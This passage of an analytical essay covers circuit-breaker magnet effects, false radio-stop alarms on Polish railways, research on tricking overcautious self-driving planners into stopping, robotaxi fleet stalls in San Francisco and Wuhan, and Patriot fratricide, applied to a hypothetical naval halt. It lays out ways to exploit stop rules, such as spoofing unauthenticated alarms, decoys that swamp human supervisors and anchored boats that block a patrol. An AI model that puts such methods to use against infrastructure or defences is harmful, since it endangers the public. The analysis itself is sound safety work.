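Market-wide halts are rare, so most researchers have studied limits on the price of a single share. Trading can continue at such a limit but not beyond it, so a seller at the lower limit is stuck only if nobody will buy at that price. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, list 33 empirical studies of limits and halts, 21 of which found a magnet effect. Studies that used more detailed data also disagree. The effect appears in 14 of the 21 studies that used prices from within the day, and in seven of the 12 that used only daily prices.

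*The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied Taiwanese stock prices within the trading day in 1998 and 1999. It allowed for momentum, the tendency of a rising price to keep rising, and still found that limits attracted prices. Data from another period confirmed the result. A 2009 paper with the same title, by Hsieh, Kim and Yang, applied a different method to individual Taiwanese trades. It found that the next price change was significantly more likely to be a rise near the upper limit and more likely to be a fall near the lower limit.

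Du, Liu and Rhee (2006), in *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect*, found that investors in South Korea placed more orders as prices approached a limit, and more of those were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. Investors also revised existing orders to trade sooner. These changes accelerated more under a narrow limit than under a wide one, which counts against a trigger as tight as China's.

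Egypt widened its daily price limits in 2002, so its market could in principle show what difference the width makes. Sifat and Mohamad list two Egyptian studies that found a magnet effect, one covering four shares from 1997 to 2002 and the other covering the wider market from 1999 to 2009. Both used daily prices, which cannot show what traders did in the minutes before a share reached its limit.

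The largest study to find the opposite effect, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2018), examined 85,725 cases between 2000 and 2011 in which a share hit its 10% limit during the day. For each case, the researchers estimated how one trade's price change affected the direction of the next. When a trade moved the price 0.1% closer to the limit, the odds that the next trade would push it the same way fell by 19% to 24% on average. This cooling-off effect was statistically significant in 72% to 76% of cases.

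This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of cases. Prices routinely bounce between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, so a rise often precedes a small fall even when no limit is near. Wan and colleagues also tested whether the pattern changed once a share had moved 9%, one percentage point from its limit, and in 87% of cases it did not change significantly. They looked only at days when the price reached the limit, which leaves out days when it came close and turned back.

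Upper and lower limits may also work differently. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) lists several studies that found a magnet effect at the upper limit but a weak effect, no effect or the reverse effect at the lower limit. Speculators may be part of the reason in China. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes a study of Shenzhen trading accounts that examined a strategy of deliberately pushing a share up to its limit and selling it the next day. Traders who do this want the price to reach the limit and do not fear being locked out.

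Findings on China's 2016 circuit breaker conflict. Jian and colleagues used minute-by-minute data on CSI 300 futures to compare the four days the breaker was in force with the last ten trading days of 2015. Sudden price jumps occurred in 1.60% of minutes under the breaker, up from 0.48% before it, and were more than twice as large. Within the four days, jumps became more likely as the index neared the 5% trigger. Demand for immediate trades rose, but the supply of waiting orders did not. However, neither the chance of an ordinary price fall nor general volatility increased.

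The result depends on only ten jumps. Jian and colleagues left out everything after the first halt on each day, because the halt would have distorted the figures, so they did not test the rush from 5% to 7% that made the breaker notorious. Sifat and Mohamad list two other studies of the 2016 breaker, of which one found a magnet effect and the other did not. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices take longer to settle. This does not show that fear of the halts caused the selling.

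### Prices that were already falling

A price nears its limit only after a large move, and whatever caused the move is usually still affecting the price. If investors sell heavily when an index is down 4.5%, they may be afraid of the circuit breaker, or they may be reacting to the same bad news that caused the fall. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to know what would have happened that day without the breaker.

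This problem affects the test in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), which presents the finished model. The test used trades from 2013 to 2020 in E-Mini futures, the contracts at the centre of the Flash Crash. As the market fell towards a trigger, volatility and trading volume rose, and further falls became more likely. The model predicts this pattern, but it would also be expected because markets are turbulent on bad days.

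One way to test for a magnet effect is to look at a similar fall in a market without a breaker. Jian and colleagues found an earlier period in which the CSI 300 moved far enough to trip the 5% trigger, had it existed. Jumps did not become significantly more likely then as the index approached that level. This supports a magnet effect, though the two falls may have differed in other ways.

According to Sifat and Mohamad, a broader 2016 study by Brogaard and Roshak compared price movements in the 2,000 largest American shares before and after single-stock halts were introduced in 2010. Shares that the rule did not yet cover served as a control group. The results suggest that well-informed traders avoided trading near the trigger so as not to set off a halt, rather than rushing to trade before one.

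Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated a market of 1,000 computer traders and compared triggers for a trading halt during the same burst of mistaken sell orders. The price fell from 10,000 by about 2,050 points with a trigger too loose to make much difference, but by only 315 with one ten times tighter. However, the simulated traders did not consider a possible halt when setting their orders, so they could not rush to beat it. The test therefore leaves out the reason Chen expects a tight trigger to backfire, which is that real traders know it is there.

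### From selling to firing

A magnet effect arises only if people who fear a halt act in ways that push the measured quantity towards the level that triggers it. Investors who want to escape a falling market have to sell, and selling lowers the index. Commanders who fear a pause have more choices, some of which may not push the measured quantity towards its trigger.

Suppose that both navies in the strait must hold fire for ten minutes once they have together fired 20 shots in a minute. One southern commander has orders to sink a northern radar boat and will lose the chance if the halt comes first. Like Subrahmanyam's investor with a bill to pay, this commander has a task to finish, and firing early adds to the count. Another southern commander has boats in the open and fears that the north will use the halt to aim at them. This commander is more like an optimist with too many borrowed shares.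 Firing first would raise the count, but pulling the boats back would add no shots and might even prevent the halt.

The choice of trigger therefore matters. Brown, Gould and Hamilton's escalation metric might include the spread of fighting to new places. Such a metric could count boats hurrying to safety as a new front, and their retreat would then help to trip the breaker.

Each of the two commanders must also consider the effect of their own shots on the count, whereas a small investor can ignore the effect of one sale on the index. With the count at 19, a commander who wants to avoid a halt can stop firing, much as Brogaard and Roshak's informed traders held back, but an opponent who wants a halt can still trigger it with a single shot.

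Chinese investors could be sure that the exchange would close, but a commander has to guess whether the enemy will obey the halt. A commander who plans to cheat can finish the task during the pause, and so has no need to hurry. But if a commander expects the enemy to cheat, the reason to strike early is stronger than the investors' reason to sell.

A pair of triggers like China's would be dangerous in the strait. Suppose that 20 shots bring a ten-minute pause, 28 shots bring a day-long halt, and the pause does not reset the count. When the boats resume, only eight more shots will trigger the longer halt, and both navies will have had ten minutes to choose their targets. Resetting the count would reduce the pressure to use those eight shots first, but it would also allow more shots before the next stop if a flash war started again. Raising the threshold for the longer halt from 28 shots to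 100 has the same drawback, because many more boats could be sunk before the halt began.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest testing their breaker in simulations. If the simulated forces do not know about the breaker, the test will favour a tight trigger for the same reason that Mizuta and Yagi's did. A better test would run the same clash with and without the breaker, and let both sides learn the rule and plan around it. Nobody has reported such a test, and no study has measured a magnet effect among weapons.

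## Triggering a machine's own stop rule: Polish trains and self-driving software

Investors in China helped bring on a halt that many of them feared. Halts can also be induced deliberately, as people have done on Polish railways and researchers have done with self-driving software in a simulator. The trains obeyed a false message, whereas the software reacted to objects that were really there, which is harder to prevent.

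### False alarms on the Polish railways

Polish trains carry an alarm system called radio-stop, which lets railway staff who see a danger on the line stop all the traffic around it at once. The signal triggers the emergency brakes of every train in range that is listening on the same channel.

At about 11:30 p.m. on Friday 25 August 2023, someone sent the signal without authorization near Szczecin, close to the German border. More than 20 trains stopped, and traffic resumed at about 2 a.m., according to the Ukrainian transport portal CFTS. The Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin also reportedly played over railway radios.

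Trains stopped again on Sunday near Białystok, in the north-east. Five stopped in the morning and set off again after a few minutes, as Radio Kielce's *Policja zatrzymała dwóch mężczyzn* reported, and more stopped around noon. By 1 p.m. on the following Tuesday, false signals had stopped another 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

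The trains obeyed because the system had no authentication, so nothing on board checked who had sent the signal. The Polish security website Niebezpiecznik pointed out that the system also had no encryption and that instructions for producing the signal were public, as reported by Notes from Poland (2023). Niebezpiecznik therefore objected to calling the incidents hacking. Nobody had broken into anything, and the brakes had worked as designed.

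An open alarm has an advantage, because any check will sometimes block a genuine warning. Suppose that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm through delays and a collision does 10,000. If a check blocks one in 1,000 genuine alarms, and each blocked alarm leads to a collision, the check causes an average of 10 units of harm for every genuine alarm sent. It is worth having only if it prevents more than ten false alarms for every genuine alarm sent.

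A railway that faces only mistakes and occasional pranks might reasonably leave out the check. But an opponent can send as many false alarms as it likes, and can choose times and places where each one does far more harm than a short delay.

Poland's Internal Security Agency, ABW (2025), announced that a 57-year-old man had spent more than a year deliberately stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław, in the south-west, at the risk of a large-scale disaster. Officers caught him in the act on 3 April 2025, after a months-long investigation. The rail operator said the Szczecin stoppages, by contrast, had disrupted only the timetable.

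### Who sent the signals

On the Sunday of the Białystok stoppages, police there detained two men, aged 24 and 29. Prosecutors charged them with sending the signal three times that morning. The older man was a police officer, and his force dismissed him within days. A court found it highly likely that both men had committed the offence and ordered them detained for three months, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). The case later went to trial, and a newspaper summary in Ground News' *The Trial over Illegal Train Stops Has Concluded* said the verdict was days away and the men faced three and a half years and one and a half years in prison.

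The charges did not cover the stoppages near Szczecin. An official also told TVN24 that another incident had followed the two men's arrest, so they cannot have sent every signal (*Investigation into series of train stoppages*, 2023).

Suspicion fell on Russia at first. Stanisław Żaryn, a senior security official, said that Russia and Belarus had been trying to destabilise Poland (Strzelecki, 2023, *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network*). After the arrests, he said that there were no grounds "at this stage" to suggest that a foreign state had inspired the stoppages (Cybersecurity Help, *Poland arrests two men in connection to railway hacking*). Niebezpiecznik thought the stoppages were most likely pranks. The anthem doesn't show who was responsible, since a prankster could play it as easily as a Russian agent.

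If a false signal froze the northern boats in the strait for ten minutes, it would be just as unclear who had sent it. The northern navy would have only minutes to identify the sender, whereas Polish investigators needed months to catch one man who kept repeating the offence in one city.

### What is replacing radio-stop

Poland had planned to replace the old radio long before the stoppages. In *Wyzwania eksploatacyjne przejścia od radia analogowego do radia cyfrowego*, a talk at the country's Railway Institute, Pawlik (2018) envisaged switching it off in 2023 or 2024 in favour of GSM-R, a European digital system. The project ran late. In a letter to a railway business association, the operator PKP PLK (2024) blamed the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and poor work by its contractors, with whom it was then in mediation.

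The new radio came into full use on the first lines, around Warsaw and Gdańsk, in December 2025. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced eleven more sections, for a total of about 1,500 kilometres, less than a tenth of the network. The operator says the system keeps outsiders from listening in or interfering and greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms. Developing Telecoms reported that testing on the Central Railway Line, one of the country's main routes, was due to start in August 2026.

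The digital system that Pawlik described gives better control over who can send an alarm, and its alarm also has no connection to the brakes. The alarm reaches the driver as an emergency call, so even a false one from someone with access to the network would stop a train only if the driver acted on it.

The European specification writers had considered automatic braking across a whole area and rejected it. A train that stops on a viaduct or in a tunnel may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. Automatic braking would also have disrupted traffic widely and required railways to rebuild and re-approve their locomotives.

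Polish drivers and accident investigators still wanted to keep automatic braking, and Pawlik proposed a compromise. A new system would track every train and brake only those inside the danger zone, and planners could mark places where it would never brake a train. A navy could borrow both ideas by pausing only the boats near the shooting and exempting any that guard the harbour, so that a false signal could never leave the harbour open.

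A digital radio failure can also stop trains. *GSM-R Outage Halts Rail Traffic* (Think WIoT, 2026) reports that one did so across Germany on the evening of 23 June 2026. An attacker who cannot forge an alarm may therefore still be able to stop trains by disabling the network that carries alarms.

### Harmless objects that stop a car

Self-driving software stops without being sent a message when its own rules classify the way ahead as unsafe. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for situations in which overly cautious rules make a car stop permanently for harmless objects. They studied behavioural planning, the part of the software that decides whether to drive on, stop or change lanes once the sensors have located everything nearby.

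They first had to define a needless stop, because a car that waits may have a good reason. They took rules from ordinary driving norms. If every stationary object is off the road, for example, and nobody is moving into the car's path, the car should keep going. In logical form:

safe to drive → does not stop

Any situation in which the left side is true but the car stops anyway counts as a flaw.

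Their search program, PlanFuzz, starts from a moment of normal driving recorded in a simulator and adds objects such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or other cars. If an object would be a hazard, for instance because it is in the lane, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest harmless place. It then runs the planning software and measures how close the software came to a decision to stop.

Suppose a car needs 2 metres of free width. If the software calculates that it has 2.3 metres with one arrangement of objects and 2.1 with another, the second is closer to causing a stop, although the car drives on in both. PlanFuzz keeps the arrangements that came closest, alters and recombines them, and tries again until the car stops or 100 rounds bring no improvement. In a comparison on selected starting points, PlanFuzz found the flaws in 46 seconds on average. Random sampling took more than four times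 as long, and an existing general-purpose tool found none of them in 24 hours.

The researchers tested two versions of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and one of Autoware, an open-source system. They found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could stop a car permanently. Another could keep it from changing lanes, so that it never reached its destination, and the last could cause an emergency stop.

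One flaw was probably a programming mistake. The other eight came from excessive caution, such as leaving too wide a margin around roadside objects or misjudging what a pedestrian or another driver was about to do. Apollo had time limits meant to end pointless waits, but in at least one case a particular arrangement of objects stopped them from working.

PlanFuzz gave the planning software the exact position and size of every object during the search, so sensor errors could not have caused the stops. Wan and colleagues then ran three of the attacks in a simulator with the complete driving systems, including sensors, and all three worked. In one, the car was still waiting on an empty road after about half an hour.

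They also drove a real car along a marked lane in a car park and ran Autoware on the recordings. The software located the roadside objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This is good evidence that the flaw does not depend on the simulator, although Autoware was not controlling the car.

These early results come from software that followed hand-written rules. Planners that learn from data may have different flaws, so the count of nine is weak evidence about the cars on the road in 2026. Wan and colleagues thought their search could be adapted to learned planners. The team also had the source code, which an enemy would usually lack.

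But people can learn to exploit a cautious machine just by watching it. Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, had reported that its cars struggled to pull away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of their caution. In another case, traffic cones that were not blocking the road held up a Waymo car for more than ten minutes, and remote staff made matters worse when they tried to help. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, and Wan and colleagues suspected the planning software but could not confirm that it was at fault.

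A patch could fix the programming mistake. The flaws that come from caution are harder to fix, because shrinking the existing margins could cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggested margins that vary with speed, since a slow car needs less room, and software that recognises suspicious arrangements of objects, but they left both for later work. Such software will sometimes misjudge ordinary rubbish, and a car that ignores the wrong box may hit something.

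### What authentication can prove

Verifying the sender would have stopped most of the false alarms in Poland. In a common method, the sender and receiver share a secret number, called a key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from the message and a counter that goes up with each message. The receiver repeats the calculation and acts on the message only if the codes match and the counter is new. A stranger cannot calculate the code without the key, and a recording of an old message fails because its counter is out of date.

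The two navies could protect a halt signal in this way, but the code would prove only that the sender had a key. If the south captured a northern boat and extracted its key, it could send valid signals until the north noticed and cancelled that key. A shared circuit breaker has a deeper problem because, if each navy may order both to stop, the south is an authorised sender and can send false alarms with a valid code.

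Authentication also cannot help when a missing message triggers the stop. Under Oktenli's rule, a weapon aborts if permission does not arrive in time. A code can only verify a permission that arrives, so it cannot show why one is missing.

With flaws like those in the driving software, there is no message to check. The box by the road is real, and the sensors detect it correctly. A feint that raises an escalation metric works the same way, because its drones are real.

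Suppose northern boats stop whenever a civilian vessel is within 200 metres, to avoid ramming it or drawing fire towards it. The strait is 6 kilometres wide, and each fishing boat blocks 400 metres of it, 200 on either side. The southern navy can close the strait to the patrol by paying 15 crews to anchor in a line across it. The northern sensors are working correctly, and better ones would only locate the fishing boats more precisely.

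Cutting the distance to 50 metres would raise the number of crews needed to 60, but it would also endanger real fishermen, because a northern boat moving at 20 metres a second covers 50 metres in two and a half seconds, compared with ten seconds for 200 metres.

Margins that vary with speed would work better here. At 5 metres a second, a margin of 50 metres again gives ten seconds to react, and 15 anchored boats would leave gaps of about 300 metres. Slowing down for 400 metres to pass between them would delay the patrol by only a minute.

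A crew on board could ask the fishermen to move, or notice that they had no nets out. An officer ashore could do much the same by radio and camera if the link worked, but the opponent might have jammed it.

### Iran's claim to have captured an American drone

The best-known military claim of this kind dates from December 2011, when Iran announced that it had an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth reconnaissance drone. Iranian media first reported that the armed forces had shot it down, but officials then said that electronic warfare specialists had brought it down largely intact. Later that month, an Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had made the drone land in the country by exploiting its automatic response to losing contact with its operators.

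The NATO-led force in Afghanistan gave a different account, saying operators had lost control of an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft during a mission over the west of the country. American officials blamed a technical fault and said they had seen no sign of hostile action. President Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for the aircraft back, but Iran refused to return it.

There are reasons to doubt both versions. Iran's story changed within days, the engineer was anonymous, and outside specialists questioned whether Iran could have deceived the protected navigation systems of an American military aircraft. But the drone Iran showed on television looked surprisingly intact for one that had come down out of control, although banners covered its underside, so viewers could not judge how hard it had landed. The United States also had a motive to blame a fault, because admitting that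 Iran had captured the drone would have cast doubt on the rest of the fleet.

The two governments agreed that the operators had lost control of the drone but disagreed about whether Iran had caused it. On Iran's account, the drone's fallback behaviour gave Iran a way to capture it. Even on the American account, in which nobody had planned to exploit the fallback, it failed to keep a secret aircraft out of Iranian hands. In 2014 Iran displayed what it said was a copy of the drone, which was evidence that Iran had studied the aircraft but not of how Iran had obtained it.

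## When a whole fleet stops: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

Driverless taxis stopped and blocked streets in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. No one is reported to have stopped them deliberately. A single car that stops when its software cannot determine how to proceed usually causes little trouble, but here many cars stopped at about the same time and got in the way of ambulances, buses and each other.

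### San Francisco's blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of San Francisco (Goytia, 2025, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

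Waymo (2026) described what went wrong in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m. they began sending far more requests than usual, and some stood at dark junctions waiting for answers, which had slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

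Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops, so not all of them happened at dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

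*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city struggled to reach the people who could have moved the cars. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

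One of these incidents came well before the surge in requests. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic so other crews could get in. One stopped car does not amount to a backlog, though, and it may have stopped for another reason.

Outside specialists at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile phone link between the cars and the remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo said the cars' requests got through but the staff could not answer them fast enough. In March 2026 the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault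 in the cars' software. But the software contributed by generating the requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

### How a backlog grows

In an invented example, cars send 20 requests a minute, and 20 remote staff each need two minutes to deal with one. Together the staff can handle ten a minute, so the queue grows by:

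requests per minute − requests handled per minute = 20 − 10 = 10 cars a minute

After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting. If the requests then stop, the staff need ten more minutes to clear the queue. The last car waits in the road for ten minutes, though its question takes only two minutes to answer.

Requests are more likely to slow than to stop completely. If they slow to eight a minute, which the staff could handle easily on an ordinary day, the queue shrinks by only two cars a minute and takes 50 minutes to clear. A slow recovery like this would fit San Francisco's records, in which reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

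Stopped cars can also create new requests by blocking other cars. Suppose that every ten waiting cars cause one more request a minute. The queue then reaches 100 after about seven minutes instead of ten. The waiting cars are then causing ten requests a minute, which is all the staff can handle. So even if the power came back, the queue would not shrink until someone towed cars away or brought in more staff.

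Something like this may have happened in San Francisco. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the company's systems treat each car as independent. Smith also suspected, without inside knowledge, that robotaxi companies sort and assign requests poorly, which can make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would.

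### What Waymo and the regulators did

Waymo told the commission that it had made two changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. In the example above, halving the requests would prevent the backlog just as well as doubling the staff. Waymo also told the city's supervisors that it could now bring in more staff during major incidents, but would not say how many.

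KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos became stuck in the parking area for the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026. The cars had struggled with crowds and heavy traffic, not with traffic lights. The president of the city's firefighters' union described lines of Waymos in which one confused car had halted all those behind it. The episode is little evidence of whether the blackout changes work, but it suggests that preparing for one kind of emergency may not help much in the next.

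California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use the state's roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials may also electronically order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Any system that accepts orders to move a whole fleet needs to verify who sent them, which Poland's railway alarm did not do.

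The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has not ruled on what caused the December stoppages. In August 2026 its staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of California, after asking how the company would protect passengers during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but staff replied in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the DMV. Commissioner Baker's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), part of the commission's wider review of its rules, dealt with administrative questions such as permits and airports. The explanation of the backlog therefore still comes mainly from Waymo, although the city's record of long waits on the hotline supports it.

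### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu, whose Apollo software researchers had found to stop needlessly, runs its largest driverless taxi service in Wuhan, in central China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars there stopped in the middle of the road and could not move. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), the city's traffic police said that their initial assessment pointed to a system failure, that passengers had got out safely and that nobody was hurt. The police were still investigating the cause.

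Press reports were more specific. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) put the number of stopped cars at about 80 to 100, on ring roads and other main roads. It reported that losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform, the central computers that support the cars, had triggered a rule that made each car stop where it was. Several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

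Some evidence points to a lost connection, but it is thin. One passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault. An unnamed industry source thought something unexpected had probably set off a safety self-check, which need not involve the cloud. On 2 April a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. In early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes.

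Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan on 1 April. In August people could hail its cars again in some outer districts, where traffic is lighter, but not in the busy centre. Users in one of these outer districts completed trips normally, while those in another could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

### China's new safety standard

In June 2026 Chinese officials finished drafting a mandatory safety standard for self-driving cars, including those in which a person must take over when asked. According to 凤凰网, the draft required such a car to cope using its own on-board systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails, and did not allow it to leave the problem to remote staff. The summary describes the required response as "reasonable", which could still mean stopping, though presumably somewhere safer than the middle of a ring road.

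Regulators approved the standard on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). TechNode reported that the final text covers remote assistance. The text also specifies when and how a car must perform a manoeuvre to reduce risk, according to the state broadcaster 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). Once the standard applies, China will refuse approval to new models that do not comply, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan about 11 months before the standard's effective date.

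### One trigger for many machines

Engineers can test one car's stop rule and reasonably conclude that it is safe, because a single car waiting at a junction blocks only one lane, other drivers go round it, and a remote employee is free to help. These conditions don't hold if the whole fleet stops for the same reason.

For example, five northern boats guard a harbour, and any one of them can hold off a raid alone. Each is out of action 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, all five are out together one ten-billionth of the time. If instead the boats stop only when a shared data link fails, and the link is down 1% of the time, all five are out together 1% of the time. Each boat is as reliable as before, but the others can no longer cover for it when it stops. An enemy who can cut the link can also choose when all five stop.

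A shared pool of supervisors creates a similar weakness even when every link works. Suppose the boats must ask permission to fire, and three officers ashore each take 30 seconds per decision, so together they can decide six requests a minute. The southern navy sends 30 cheap decoys, followed by one landing craft. The boats send a request for each decoy, so the request about the landing craft waits five minutes before anyone looks at it. Under Oktenli's rule, an unanswered request soon counts as a refusal, so overloading the officers would have much the same effect as jamming the radio.

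The officers could deal with the most urgent requests first. Waymo says it has adopted a similar system for operational problems, according to a summary of the March hearing by the county transport authority, SFCTA. An opponent would then try to make the decoys look urgent. Reserve officers would help more, if they could start within a minute or two. Nobody in San Francisco or Wuhan was trying to overload anything, so these cases show that a fleet can stop this way but not how easily an enemy could cause it.

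### Stopping or carrying on

If the press reports are right, the Wuhan cars were crudely fail-safe. A fail-operational car would have kept driving, perhaps more slowly or only as far as a safe place to park. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's definition of a safe fallback needs a minimum standard. If a car merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he would arguably say it still needs a person ready to take over.

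The choice between the two designs can be put as a comparison. A car that is unsure should carry on if:

chance of a mistake × harm from a mistake < harm from stopping

Suppose that a car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misjudging a dark junction, and that a collision would do 1,000 units of harm. Driving on would do 0.1 units of harm on average. If waiting on a quiet street would do 0.02 units, the car should wait. If 100 other cars are already blocking the roads, one more stop could delay an ambulance and do 1 unit of harm, so the car should go, even though the junction and the chance of a mistake are the same. A car needs information about the rest of the fleet to choose well, which is why Smith's point about treating the cars as one system matters.

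A car that keeps going when it should stop can also be dangerous, as incidents on California's freeways showed in November 2026. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The DMV barred the company's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. The report does not link these incidents to the changes Waymo made after the blackout.

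They also suggest that the vehicles in a fleet can all make the same mistake, as well as all stop at once. Cars with the same software are likely to misread a closure in the same way, so the chance of a second mistake after the first is much higher than the 1 in 10,000 in the example. A weapon that keeps its defences active after losing contact runs this risk too, and its mistakes may kill people. A navy could put differently written software on half its boats, so that one error would be less likely to affect them all. But it would have to test and maintain two systems, and two teams working from the same instructions might still make the same mistake.

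## Halting an automated air defence: Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. After the first loss, commanders put the missile launchers on standby. According to the most detailed account of the second loss, the order to end the standby caused the missile to launch. Nobody reports that Iraq exploited the standby, so the case is evidence of the dangers of halting and restarting a defence, but not of how an enemy would exploit a halt.

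### Two settings that are easy to confuse

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer classifies the objects that the radar detects by how they fly and whether they answer an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). The classes include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

The crew can choose between two modes, as Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explained. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if the crew approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. The launchers also have their own setting, which gives four combinations:

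| | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires only if the crew approves |
| Automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires unless the crew stops it |

Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley warned in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

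### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the board of inquiry's finding that the Tornado's descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

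Several safeguards then failed. The Tornado did not respond to the encrypted IFF challenge, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not detect. The battery could also have tried an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had little information about the wider air traffic.

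The crew had about a minute to decide. According to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot. The Army had trained its crews to fire early and trust the system. Even a short delay might have saved the Tornado. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

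The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, pointed to the volume of friendly air traffic. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If the computer had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time.

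### Standby, and an attack on a Patriot radar

After the Tornado's loss, according to Hawley, commanders told the batteries to put their launchers on standby but let them stay in automatic mode, with the radars and computers still running. The commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before anything fired.

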